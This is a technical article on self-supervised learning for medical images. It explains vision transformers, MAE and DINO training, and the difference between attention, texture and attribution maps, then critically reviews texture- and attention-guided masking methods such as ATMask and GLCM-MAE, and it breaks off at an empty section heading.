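# Salience maps and texture-aware masking in self-supervised medical imaging: do the maps show what a model relies on?

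## How self-supervised medical image models work, and what a map of them could explain

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on images without labels, using a task made from the images themselves. It suits medical imaging because hospitals hold large archives of scans, but labelling them reliably takes specialists' time. The trained network turns a scan into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers then add a small component that turns the representation into a diagnosis. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an increasingly common starting point for clinical AI, with developers pretraining one network on a large image collection, freezing it, and fitting diagnostic classifiers on its output.

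A salience map (or saliency map) scores each region of an image and usually appears as a coloured overlay. During training, some methods use a salience map based on image texture to decide which parts of a scan to hide from the network. After training, developers overlay a different kind of salience map on a scan and present it as a picture of what the model "looks at". Whether that description is accurate depends on how the model gets from the pixels to a diagnosis.

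### One chest X-ray, from pixels to diagnosis

One example is RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model from Microsoft that was trained on about 838,000 X-rays without labels or reports (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision*). It is a vision transformer (ViT). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing by using patches of an image in place of words.

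The network takes an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 patches. A trained linear layer converts the pixel values of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. The network adds a second vector to each token to encode the patch's place in the grid, since the later layers would otherwise have no information about whether a patch came from the top or the bottom of the lung. It also puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. This token corresponds to no patch, starts out the same for every image, and gathers information from the other tokens.

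The 1,370 tokens then pass through twelve layers. Each layer first lets the tokens exchange information through attention and then processes every token separately with a small network. In the attention step, trained linear maps derive three shorter vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

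weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens, so the weights for each token *i* add up to 1. The layer then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of all the value vectors and adds the result to token *i*'s existing vector. A ViT of this size runs twelve such operations in parallel in every layer. Each is called an attention head (unrelated to the diagnostic head below) and has its own queries, keys and values, which are vectors of 64 numbers.

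An attention map shows the weights that the class token gives to the 1,369 patches, displayed as colours on the 37 by 37 grid. With twelve layers and twelve attention heads in each, one X-ray yields 144 such maps, so anyone who shows a single map has chosen a layer and either chosen a head or averaged the heads. Each layer also mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer the token at the lower left of the grid may carry information from anywhere in the chest.

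After the final layer, the class token's 768 numbers usually serve as the representation. Everything up to this point is the encoder. The head comes next, often a single linear layer. For a finding such as pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) it computes a score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the representation and *w* and *b* are numbers that the head learned from labelled scans. A standard function turns the score into a probability.

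Some systems discard the class token. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes one that drafts radiology reports with a descendant of RAD-DINO and passes on only its 1,369 patch tokens. In such a system, the class token's attention in the last layer cannot affect the output. That attention could still be mapped, but a viewer could not tell from the map that the output doesn't depend on it.

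### Two ways of training without labels

Before training, the encoder's weights are arbitrary numbers. The survey *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) distinguishes two groups of training methods. Methods in the first group, such as the masked autoencoder (MAE), damage an image and train the network to recover what was lost. Those in the second, such as DINO, train the network to tell images apart, often by giving similar outputs for different views of the same image.

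*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MAE with ordinary photographs. The MAE cuts an image into patches and removes a random 75% of them. With a common setting of 196 patches, the encoder receives only the remaining 49. A second, smaller network, the decoder, takes the encoded patches and a placeholder for each missing one, and predicts the missing pixel values. The training error is the mean squared difference between predicted and true pixels, measured only on the hidden patches. After training, developers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

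Masking three quarters of the patches forces the network to use the wider arrangement of the image. If only a few were missing, it could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and surfaces, because neighbouring patches resemble each other. He and colleagues chose which patches to mask at random. Later work chose them by texture, which changes the parts of a scan that the network is trained to reconstruct. Implementations also differ in how they hide a patch. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set the hidden patches to zero before the encoder and leave them in the sequence.

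Two features of the MAE matter for interpreting any map made from it. First, mean squared error treats the pixels of a lung nodule and those of a printed letter "R" alike, so the objective does not account for medical importance. Second, He and colleagues add a "dummy token" during pretraining only so that a later classifier will have a class token to use. The reconstruction error is never computed at that token's position, and no other objective trains it to summarise the image. Its attention before fine-tuning is therefore a doubtful guide to what the encoder has learned.

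DINO gives the class token a proper job. The method, from Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. From each image it takes two large crops, which typically cover more than half of the picture, and several small ones, and it alters their colours and blurs some of them. The student processes all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. A projection head, used only in training, sits on the class token of each network and produces a probability distribution over a set of outputs that have no names. The student learns to match the teacher's distribution across different crops, by minimising

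Σ *H*(*P*ₜ(*x*), *P*ₛ(*x*′)), with *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *a* log *b*

where *P*ₜ and *P*ₛ are the teacher's and the student's distributions, *x* is a large crop and *x*′ any other crop of the same image. A small crop of one lung base must lead the student to the output that the teacher gives for most of the chest.

The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's past weights, so the teacher needs no separate training. After each step, they become λ times their old value plus (1 − λ) times the student's, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1. The two networks could match perfectly without learning anything if they gave the same output for every image. Caron and colleagues prevent this by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways. Centring subtracts a running average, which stops any single output from dominating but pushes towards a flat distribution. Sharpening counteracts that flattening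 by making the distribution more peaked.

Scardecchia explains that the class token learns a summary of the whole image through the matching task. Its name is misleading, because no class is involved. The summary may hold whatever helps the student match the teacher. In a chest X-ray, this could be disease, but it could equally be body build, exposure or the style of a particular scanner.

RAD-DINO uses both ideas. It starts from the weights of DINOv2, a successor to DINO trained on natural images, and trains for another 60,000 steps on chest X-rays. One part of its objective matches crops as above. In the other part, the student receives an image with random patches masked and predicts the teacher's features for them. This is masked image modelling, but RAD-DINO is not an MAE, because it never predicts pixels. Pérez-García and colleagues made the crops larger and the blurring milder than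 in the original recipe, because disease findings depend on texture and context, which small, blurred crops would lose.

### What "relies on" means, with and without a head

Labels enter training when someone adds the head. The option that takes the least compute is linear probing, which *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) describes as keeping the encoder frozen and training only a new linear layer. This leaves the encoder's attention exactly as it was after self-supervised training. Fine-tuning also uses the labels to change the encoder's own weights, either in all layers or in the last few. Training on the diagnosis then changes the attention too, so a map made afterwards describes the fine-tuned model.

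When a model has a head, "what does the model rely on?" has a reasonably clear meaning. One can ask which regions of the X-ray a named output, such as the pneumothorax score, depends on. The encoder alone has no such output. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) contrasts a predictor of prostate cancer risk, where each output is a quantity the user knows, with an encoder whose output axes correspond to nothing the user could name. It is not useful to ask why the 212th of an encoder's 768 numbers is high. One can still ask which regions the representation as a whole depends on, but a vector can change in many directions, and somebody has to decide which changes count.

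An encoder can respond to a feature that has no effect on a particular diagnosis. Suppose that a text marker in the corner of the film shifts the representation from *h* to *h* + *δ*. The linear head's pneumothorax score then shifts by *w* · *δ*. If that product is zero, the marker has no effect on this diagnosis. Another head on the same encoder, say for an enlarged heart, has a different *w* and may respond strongly to the marker. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) makes the same point about chest X-ray models, where the presence of information about patients' racial identity in the representation is not enough to show that the prediction layer uses it. A head can still use only what the encoder preserves, so if a small nodule leaves no trace in *h*, no head can recover it.

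So anyone claiming that "the model relies on the marker" needs to specify which output they mean. With a frozen encoder and fourteen heads for fourteen findings, we can ask whether each diagnosis relies on the marker, and separately whether the representation does, but the encoder's attention map is the same for all of these questions.

### Three things called a salience map

Writers use "salience map" for objects with very little in common beyond the coloured overlay.

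A program computes a texture map from the pixels alone, without using a trained model. It might, for instance, measure how much the grey values vary within each patch and give rough patches a high score. The map shows where the image is rough or smooth, by whatever measure of texture the programmer chose. If a training method uses the map to choose its masks, the map also shows which regions the method was more likely to hide. It does not show what the network learned from those regions, and it would be the same however well or badly the network performed.

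An attention map gives the exact proportions in which the class token mixes the patches' value vectors in one layer and attention head of a transformer. Computing it requires no diagnosis, which makes it convenient for self-supervised encoders. But *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) stresses that attention is not tied to any output class. The weights also leave out what the value vectors contain and what the later layers and the output head do with them. A large weight on a patch may come from disease or from the network's internal processing, as with high-norm tokens, which receive large weights although their patches show little.

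An attribution map starts from a chosen output, such as a pneumothorax score, and estimates how much each region of the image contributed to it. Some methods compute gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input or in an inner layer. Others pass the score backwards through the network using fixed relevance rules, and others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Of the three kinds of map, this one comes closest to answering the question a doctor is likely to have. But each method defines "contributed" slightly differently, so two correctly coded attribution maps of the same score can disagree. An encoder without a head produces no such score, so the method needs a substitute, and the map explains that substitute instead.

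### Faithful and plausible

Attention and attribution maps can be judged by two standards, plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models whose terms also apply to images, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A map of a scan is plausible if it closely matches what a doctor would expect to see highlighted, and faithful if it closely matches what the output depends on.

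A pneumothorax classifier might be trained on films that came partly from a ward for very sick patients, where every film bore the same text marker. The model could then learn the marker as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. Covering the marker on a new film would make the model's score drop sharply, while covering the edge of the collapsed lung would barely change it. A map that highlighted the lung edge would be plausible, because it would convince a radiologist, but it would not be faithful to what the model relies on. A map that highlighted the marker would be faithful, though a radiologist might well dismiss it as a glitch. The faithful map is more valuable because it shows the developer that the model is unfit for use.

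Poolpol and colleagues describe the same two cases for breast MRI. They add that the first can easily arise because a map may overlap a lesion due to the structure of the image or the way the software prepared it, regardless of what the model used. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is, as dependent on the user's knowledge and biases, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation can deceive.

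A doctor's approval therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend the objection to reference answers provided by people, which in this field would include a radiologist's outline of the lesion. Better performance by users does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

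A map can be tested as an account of what the model relies on. If the map ranks a region as important, removing that region should change the model's output, and removing the lowest-ranked regions should not. This test assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg set out without endorsing. An enlarged heart, for example, is identified by its width relative to the chest's, and a map with one number per region cannot express that comparison. Partly because every explanation simplifies the model in some such way, Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness to be measured by degree, so that a method could count as faithful enough for one model, task or group of images but not for another.

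## Masking chosen by image texture

An MAE with random masking hides every patch with the same probability, whether the patch shows a tumour or the air beside the patient. This works well for photographs, but in a scan the part that matters to a doctor is often very small. *Keep the Core* (2025), a paper on outlining lesions in brain MRI, argues that masking 75% of the patches will often hide a small lesion completely, so the network uses its capacity to learn to rebuild healthy anatomy. At that ratio, a lesion that fits inside one patch is hidden in three masks out of four, and a lesion covering two patches is completely hidden in about 56% of masks. When no visible patch shows any of the lesion, the network's best prediction is healthy tissue.

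Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Texture-aware Masking for Self-Supervised Learning in 3D Dental CBCT Analysis*, are concerned that large parts of a dental scan are nearly uniform, so random masking makes the network use much of its training to fill them in. Their method, ATMask, is meant to hide patches with a lot of texture more often. If lesions are textured, this makes the problem of vanishing lesions worse. *Keep the Core* accordingly recommends leaving the critical patches visible and reconstructing their surroundings instead. *AnatoMask* (2024) argues that organs vary too much for uniform masking and hides the regions that the network reconstructs worst. These researchers agree that random masking is wasteful but disagree about which patches to hide.

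### How ATMask builds its map and its masks

ATMask works on cone-beam CT (CBCT), a three-dimensional X-ray scan that dentists use to plan implants and examine roots. To make the texture map, the program first measures edges within each two-dimensional slice *I*:

*G* = √((*I* ∗ *S*ₓ)² + (*I* ∗ *S*ᵧ)²)

*S*ₓ and *S*ᵧ are Sobel filters, small grids of weights that compare the pixels to the left of a point with those to the right, and the pixels above it with those below. The symbol ∗ means sliding the filter across the slice. *G* is large at sharp borders, such as the one between a tooth and the air. The program then measures how widely the grey values scatter in a small window around each point, using the ordinary formula for variance:

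*V* = mean(*I*²) − (mean(*I*))²

It rescales *G* and *V* to run from 0 to 1 and mixes them:

*U* = *αG* + (1 − *α*)*V*

In the authors' tests, *α* = 0.6 worked best.

Next, the program divides the slices into groups of neighbours. At each position, it assigns the group's highest *U* to every slice in the group. It smooths and rescales the three-dimensional map, then averages it within each patch, a cube 16 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) on a side. Patches whose average exceeds a threshold *τ* count as high-texture.

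With *N* patches and a masking ratio *r*, ATMask hides *m* = *rN* of them. It sends a share *β* of these masks to the high-texture patches, unless there are too few of those to absorb them:

*m*ₕ = min(*βm*, *N*ₕ)

where *N*ₕ is the number of high-texture patches. It picks *m*ₕ of them at random and then draws the remaining masks at random "from the rest of the patches". The network receives the scan with the hidden voxels set to zero and then trains like any other MAE. The method works with any reconstruction network.

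Yang and colleagues call the result an "inter-slice texture variation map" because they consider the hard parts of a jaw to be those where texture changes from one slice to the next. However, their formulas compute each score from a single slice and take the maximum, without subtracting one slice from another. A straight metal post that looks identical in ten successive slices therefore scores high in all ten, because its outline is sharp in each. At a flat horizontal boundary between a uniform dark slice and a uniform bright one, both slices score zero away from the rim, despite the abrupt change between them.

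Each score is also an average over a patch, which at the authors' resampled resolution of 0.5 mm is an 8 mm cube of 4,096 voxels. The canal of the jaw nerve is faint and much thinner than a patch. Its edges have small gradients and it fills only a few of the voxels in the average, so nearby teeth and dense bone probably determine the score, although the authors argue that their map highlights the canal. In any case, *Patch size and its effect on representations in MAEs* (2026) found that MAEs struggle to represent objects smaller than a patch.

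### An example with 512 patches

A cube 128 voxels on a side contains 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 patches, and 75% masking hides 384 of them. Suppose 120 of the patches count as high-texture. At *β* = 0.5 the rule allots 192 masks to high-texture patches, but there are only 120, so ATMask hides them all and spreads the other 264 masks over the 392 smoother patches.

At *β* = 0.1, the rule assigns only 38 masks to high-texture patches, and the outcome depends on where the other 346 go. "The rest of the patches" could mean every patch not yet masked, including 82 high-texture ones, or only the smoother patches.

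| Masking rule | High-texture patches hidden | Other patches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 90 of 120 (75%) | 294 of 392 (75%) |
| *β* = 0.5 | 120 of 120 (100%) | 264 of 392 (67%) |
| *β* = 0.1, remaining masks drawn from all patches left | about 98 of 120 (82%) | about 286 of 392 (73%) |
| *β* = 0.1, remaining masks drawn from smoother patches only | 38 of 120 (32%) | 346 of 392 (88%) |

Yang and colleagues write that the procedure favours hiding high-texture regions. At *β* = 0.1, this is true only if the remaining masks can fall on any patch. If they are limited to smoother patches, the procedure favours leaving high-texture regions visible.

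### Results on teeth, nerves and implants

Yang and colleagues give the size of their pretraining collection as 6,314 CBCT scans, although the sources they list add up to 5,692 (2,287 public and 3,405 private). After pretraining, they fine-tuned each network with labels on three tasks: outlining teeth, outlining the canal of the nerve that runs through the lower jaw, and predicting where an implant should go. They scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and the reference region divided by the sum of their sizes, so 100% is a perfect match. These are the scores for SwinUNETR, a segmentation network with a transformer encoder:

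| Task | Test scans | No pretraining | Plain MAE | ATMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth | about 30 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 74.1 |
| Jaw nerve | about 30 | 76.35 | 76.93 | 78.87 |
| Implant planning | 253 | 44.03 | 45.36 | 47.27 |

ATMask gains between one and two points over the plain MAE with the same network. With UNet, an older convolutional network, the gains are 0.4, 0.65 and 1.35 points. All six comparisons favour ATMask, which is some evidence that it helps, but the results have no error bars, and with some thirty test scans a one-point difference may depend on which scans were in the test set. The choice of network matters at least as much. UNet++, a variant of UNet, scored 74.6 on teeth without pretraining, more than SwinUNETR with ATMask. On implant planning, VoCo, which learns by comparing crops of a scan and masks nothing, reached 47.10 with SwinUNETR, compared with 47.27 for ATMask.

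The largest gain, on the jaw nerve, is also in doubt because the plain MAE baseline may be misreported. Its scores with SwinUNETR are identical on all three measures to those of S²DC, another method in the same table. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the true baseline is unknown.

In the paper's tuning experiments, sending more masks to textured patches made the encoder worse at implant planning, which fits badly with the idea behind the method. The Dice score fell steadily as *β* rose from 0.1 to 0.5. If the remaining masks can fall on any patch, the best setting tested, 0.1, is the one closest to random masking, though in the example above it still hides about eight more high-texture patches than chance would. If the remaining masks go only to smoother patches, 0.1 is the setting that leaves the most texture visible.

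A separate experiment varied the "mask ratio" in high-texture regions. The Dice score was highest, at 47.68, with a ratio of 0.65, and fell to 45.46 at 0.85. Yang and colleagues interpret the best ratio as hiding about 65% of the high-texture patches. If that is right, and the overall ratio stayed at 75%, their best setting hides texture less often than random masking does. At a ratio of 0.75, where the two schemes should roughly coincide, the score was 46.51, close to the 46.33 of a plain MAE with UNet, apparently the network used in this experiment. The comparison with random masking is an inference, since the paper does not explain how the ratio relates to *β*. But when discussing high masking ratios, Yang and colleagues credit ATMask with "preserving critical information within the limited unmasked regions", which is odd for a method designed to hide that information.

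None of the three tasks involves detecting disease, and a method that improves segmentation may not improve diagnosis. In *An OpenMind for 3D medical vision self-supervised learning*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2024) pretrained networks by several methods on 114,000 head-and-neck volumes, nearly all of them MRI, and fine-tuned them for segmentation and classification. The plain MAE had the best average Dice score for segmentation with both network designs, but was among the weakest methods at classification. With the convolutional network, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 65.7%, against 68.7% for VoCo. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues warn that their classification results are less reliable than their segmentation results. Even so, ATMask's scores on teeth are weak grounds for expecting it to help find a tumour.

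*Rhamba* (2026) gives somewhat more support for guided masking in diagnosis. Two of its three schemes for masking by brain region significantly outperformed random masking of the same number of patches on a disease classification task with functional brain MRI. However, these schemes chose patches by anatomy, not texture.

Yang and colleagues also did not test what their fine-tuned networks rely on. They did not cover parts of a scan to see whether the output changed, or compare results on scans with and without metal. Metal artefacts appear in only two of the tooth-segmentation pictures, where ATMask's outlines look cleaner than those of three competing methods. Two chosen pictures cannot establish that the network handles metal artefacts well in general.

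### Texture in the training error

In *Focus on Texture*, Madan, Satia and colleagues (2025) present GLCM-MAE, which keeps the masks random, at 75%, but changes how training scores the reconstruction. They object that mean squared error rewards blur. Suppose a hidden patch contains a fine checkerboard of black (0) and white (1) pixels, and the visible patches reveal the pattern but not which colour comes first. Predicting mid-grey everywhere gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. Predicting a crisp checkerboard gives 0 if the starting colour is right and 1 if it is wrong, or 0.5 on average. A network trained on this error therefore learns to predict grey. Strong edges in a photograph survive this smoothing, but in an ultrasound image the grain of the tissue may be what distinguishes a tumour.

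The grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM) is a table of how often a pixel of one grey level sits next to a pixel of another. In a checkerboard of 16 by 16 pixels, all 240 horizontally adjacent pairs join black and white, and the table is the same whether the top-left pixel is black or white. If the checkerboard is blurred to a uniform grey, all 240 pairs join two grey pixels. An error based on these tables is therefore zero between the two checkerboards, but not between a checkerboard and its blurred version.

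Plain counting provides no gradients for training, because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the counts unchanged. Madan and colleagues therefore let each pixel count partly towards several nearby grey levels. They compute the resulting soft tables for horizontally and vertically adjacent pixels in each hidden patch. The GLCM error is the squared difference between the predicted and true tables. The first 200 epochs (passes through the data) use mean squared error alone. The next 200 add the GLCM error and a measure of structural similarity, and cut the weight of the mean squared error to a tenth.

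All four of their tasks involve disease, unlike ATMask's. After fine-tuning with labels, accuracy rose over a plain MAE from 0.928 to 0.949 for gallbladder cancer in ultrasound, from 0.892 to 0.923 for breast cancer in ultrasound, from 0.949 to 0.955 for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and by 0.6 percentage points for COVID-19 in CT. The p-values range from 0.005 to 0.048. On the pneumonia test set of 624 images, the gain is about four more images classified correctly.

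It is hard to tell how much of this is due to texture. On the gallbladder data, the GLCM error by itself gave 0.930, barely above the 0.928 of mean squared error. Combining the two gave 0.939, and adding structural similarity gave 0.949, the score of the full version. The paper does not report a result for mean squared error plus structural similarity without the GLCM, so what the GLCM adds to the full version can't be isolated.

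The reviewers at MICCAI, the medical imaging conference where the paper appeared, were divided. One considered the technical contribution modest, the gains small on some tasks and the statistical evidence limited, and still recommended rejection after the authors replied. Another recommended acceptance but raised the possibility of overfitting to texture. In their reply, Madan and colleagues conceded that tasks requiring shape features may not benefit. On overfitting, they said that their reconstructions of held-out images match the originals on Haralick features, a standard set of texture measurements. That is a weak answer because Haralick features summarize the co-occurrence matrix. The match confirms that the network learned to reduce its training error, but it doesn't address the reviewer's concern about what a classifier would do with the result.

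In *Masked-Diffusion Autoencoders for 3D Medical Vision Representation Learning*, Tu, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer another way to account for texture without using it to choose masks. They argue that high masking ratios limit the network's exposure to fine texture. In addition to masking, their method adds noise to the visible regions and trains the network to remove it, so the network learns structure from the masked regions and texture from the visible ones.

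### High-entropy patches, hidden or left visible

Entropy is a different way to score texture. Florindo and de Moura (2026), in *A multifractal-based masked auto-encoder*, describe a method called MO-MAE, which Florindo and de Moura had first published in conference proceedings in 2025. For each patch, the program sorts the pixels into bins by grey level and computes the Rényi entropy

*R* = (1 / (1 − *q*)) · log Σ *p*ⱼ^*q*

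where *p*ⱼ is the share of pixels in bin *j*. The authors settled on *q* = 2, which reduces this to −log Σ *p*ⱼ². The sum is the chance that two pixels picked at random fall in the same bin, so the entropy is zero for a uniform patch and grows as the grey values spread over more bins.

MO-MAE's score measures the variety of grey values in a patch, which is texture only in a loose sense because the positions of the pixels don't affect the score. Shuffling the pixels of a patch leaves its entropy unchanged, and a checkerboard scores the same as a patch with a black left half and a white right half, although their co-occurrence matrices are very different. The scale in these formulas is the width of the grey-level bins, even though "multifractal" suggests structure at several spatial scales.

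It is also unclear which patches MO-MAE hides. In the abstract, Florindo and de Moura say they focus the masking on complex areas so that the model learns to reconstruct them. In the method section and the conclusion, however, the encoder receives the patches with the highest entropy, so those stay visible and the network reconstructs the smoother 75%. The inequality that defines the ordering would instead select the patches with the lowest entropy. The written description of the method is probably the best guide, and by that description MO-MAE does the opposite of what ATMask is meant to do. The selection is also not random, so unless the program alters the images between epochs, the network sees the same quarter of each image every time, whereas with a random mask the visible patches would change.

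On eleven small classification datasets from the MedMNIST collection, a fine-tuned MO-MAE had a higher average area under the precision-recall curve than a fine-tuned plain MAE (0.964 versus 0.940), with an improvement on every dataset. Average accuracy rose only from 0.855 to 0.862, and it fell on six of the eleven datasets. On RetinaMNIST, one of the two smallest, accuracy rose from 0.497 to 0.588. Without that dataset, the average change in accuracy is practically zero.

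The same two researchers, Florindo and Moura (2026), later tried the reverse in *Entropy-Guided Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Classification*. They replace the all-or-nothing mask with random noise whose variance equals the entropy of the patch, which most degrades the patches with the most varied grey values. They present this, too, as focusing the training on informative regions. They report benefits both from leaving high-entropy patches visible and from degrading them, so the benefits are poor evidence for either explanation. None of these papers reports a direct test, which would hide textured patches more often than chance in one run and less often than chance in another, with everything else fixed.

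### Metal streaks, noise and printed letters

All these methods treat texture as a sign of useful information, but scanners also produce texture. In dentistry, the obvious cause is metal, which absorbs the low-energy part of an X-ray beam more than the high-energy part. Evli, Önder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ex Vivo Quantitative Evaluation of Beam Hardening Artifacts at Various Implant Locations* that standard reconstruction software treats the beam as having a single energy, and this mismatch produces dark and bright streaks. They placed titanium implants in the jaw of a cadaver and measured small regions that contained no metal. In one region beside an implant, the average grey value rose from 3.27 before the operation to 3.98 after it, in the study's rescaled units.

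ATMask's variance term, *V*, responds to the spread of grey values within a region. Vasegh, Safi and colleagues (2026) measured almost the same quantity in *What Drives Metal Artifacts in CBCT?* They put a tube of uniform liquid into a tooth socket of a dry human upper jaw and scanned it on four machines with different metal objects nearby. The liquid has no structure, so all variation inside the tube comes from the imaging. The standard deviation of its grey values was about 13 units higher with three metal objects than with one, about 10 units higher with the metal on the same side of the jaw than on the opposite side, and 14 to 15 units higher with amalgam or cobalt-chromium than with titanium. *V* is the square of such a standard deviation, so it should rise in the same places.

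That last step is an inference. Vasegh and colleagues used finer voxels than ATMask does, and resampling to 0.5 mm would average away some of the variation, though broad streaks would remain. The size of the effect on the masks also depends on the threshold *τ*, and Yang and colleagues do not give its value in their main text. Their rescaling step could also affect the masks, because a metal crown that produces the sharpest edge in a slice would set the top of the scale and lower the scores of ordinary tissue. Yang and colleagues clip the brightest grey values before training, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

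Radiotherapy researchers treat high local variance as a sign of image damage, whereas ATMask treats it as a reason to study the region. *HyperSight CBCT dose calculation accuracy for adaptive head and neck radiotherapy* (2026) measures the severity of metal artefacts with an index based on the difference in variance between the slice with the most variation in the mouth and the slice with the least. Such artefacts are common. That trial found them in 22 of 25 patients, and *Assessing the generalisability of radiomics features* (2022) reports them in 104 of 109 head-and-neck CT scans.

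Noise has a similar effect. *Variability in CT lung-nodule quantification* (2016) describes CT scans of a container of water in which a lower radiation dose or a sharper reconstruction setting widened the spread of the pixel values while their mean stayed stable. A wider spread raises local variance and, in general, entropy, so both ATMask and MO-MAE would tend to rate the same tissue as more textured in a noisier scan. ATMask probably makes this worse by taking the maximum over a group of slices, which keeps the most extreme of several noisy values at each position.

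Co-occurrence matrices detect subtler faults. *Technical Note: Proof of concept for radiomics-based quality assurance for computed tomography* (2019) examined a CT scanner with a faint artefact that routine daily checks had missed and that disappeared only when engineers replaced the X-ray tube. Almost half of the texture features measured on a test object deviated greatly from those of other scanners, and the three largest deviations were in features based on co-occurrence matrices or on runs of equal grey values. GLCM-MAE trains a network to reproduce such matrices, so the network may also learn to reproduce the signature of a particular scanner, a possibility Madan and colleagues did not test.

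X-ray films and ultrasound images often contain printed letters, though CBCT volumes rarely do. None of these studies measured how such letters score, but a calculation gives a fair estimate. With grey values between 0 and 1, a window that is half white letter and half black background has a variance of 0.25, the highest possible, and the letter's edges come near the top of the Sobel filter's range. ATMask would therefore rank a crisp letter near the top for texture, at least in a patch that the letter fills reasonably well. Rényi entropy would put the same letter near the bottom. A patch that is 20% white and 80% black has an entropy of −log(0.2² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.39, while a patch of soft tissue spread evenly over 20 grey levels has an entropy of log 20 ≈ 3.0.

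Giving an artefact a high texture score changes what the network is trained to reconstruct. Suppose that 40 of the 120 high-texture patches in the earlier example contain streaks and no anatomy of interest. Of the 38 masks that ATMask reserves for high-texture patches at *β* = 0.1, about 13 would then land on streaks. The network learns little from pure noise, which is unpredictable from the surroundings, but streaks radiate from the metal, so it could learn to reconstruct them. The encoder might then represent metal in some detail, though whether a diagnostic model would use that information as a shortcut depends on the head and the labels.

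Wald and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether artificial regions harm this kind of training. Many of the head scans in their collection had faces blurred or blanked out to protect patients' privacy. Leaving those regions out of the reconstruction error improved segmentation after fine-tuning, both for the plain MAE and for a variant. Researchers could test the effect of metal in the same way, by leaving streaked regions out of ATMask's masks or its training error, fine-tuning again, and comparing the results on patients with and without fillings. Yang and colleagues report no such comparison.

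## Masking chosen by attention, text or anatomy

A texture map gives a high score to anything rough, whether it is a tumour or a metal streak. Other methods choose the mask using more information about what the image contains. They may use the attention of the network being trained, a second model that links images to text, or a filter or segmentation network designed to find a particular organ.

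### The teacher's attention picks the patches

*What to Hide from Your Students* (Kakogeorgiou, Gidaris and colleagues, 2022) introduced attention-guided masking, or AttMask, on ordinary photographs. It suits training schemes with a student and a teacher, because the teacher already processes the whole image and its attention requires no extra computation. AttMask averages the class token's attention over all heads in the teacher's last layer and ranks the patches by it. It hides the top-ranked patches from the student, which learns to predict the teacher's features for them. About half of the large crops stay unmasked, and in the rest the share of hidden patches varies at random between 10% and 50%.

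The argument for masking highly attended patches is that a random mask usually leaves enough of an object visible to identify it. Highly attended patches tend to form a connected region containing the object's most recognisable parts, so hiding them makes the task harder. This can make the task too hard, so one variant leaves a few of the highest-ranked patches visible as hints.

*Co-distilled attention guided masked image modeling with noisy teacher for self-supervised learning* (Jiang, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) adapts the idea to CT in a method called DAGMaN, pretrained on 10,412 three-dimensional scans. The network is a Swin transformer, whose patches exchange information only within small windows. It has no class token, so it has no whole-image attention by which to rank patches. DAGMaN therefore adds two ordinary ViT blocks with a class token to the third of the network's four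 stages and ranks the patches by that token's attention.

DAGMaN hides the top-ranked 70% of patches, except for some that it leaves visible as hints. If the hint share of 10% refers to all patches, as in AttMask, then DAGMaN hides 600 patches in a scan of 1,000, and the student receives 100 highly ranked patches and the 300 lowest-ranked ones. The student learns to predict the missing voxel values and to match the teacher's features for both the hidden patches and the whole scan.

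This kind of masking can reduce the diversity of the attention heads, which are useful partly because they attend to different things. Jiang and colleagues used entropy to measure how much the heads varied in the distances over which they attend. Entropy is high when some heads attend to nearby patches and others attend across the scan. Guided masking alone lowered the average entropy in the first and fourth stages. Jiang and colleagues call this loss of diversity inevitable but don't explain what causes it. A likely explanation is that the mask comes from the average of the heads, so it covers the regions that most heads already attend to, and training then pushes every head towards representing them.

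Their remedy is a noisy teacher, which receives each scan with a random 70% of its patches set to zero. Its output for the same scan therefore changes from one pass to the next. If the attention map comes from the same pass, as their diagram suggests, the mask changes too, and the student has no fixed set of regions to specialise in. Even with random masks, the noisy teacher raised the entropy in the second and third stages. Combined with guided masking, it gave high entropy in the first three.

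### From a sentence to a mask

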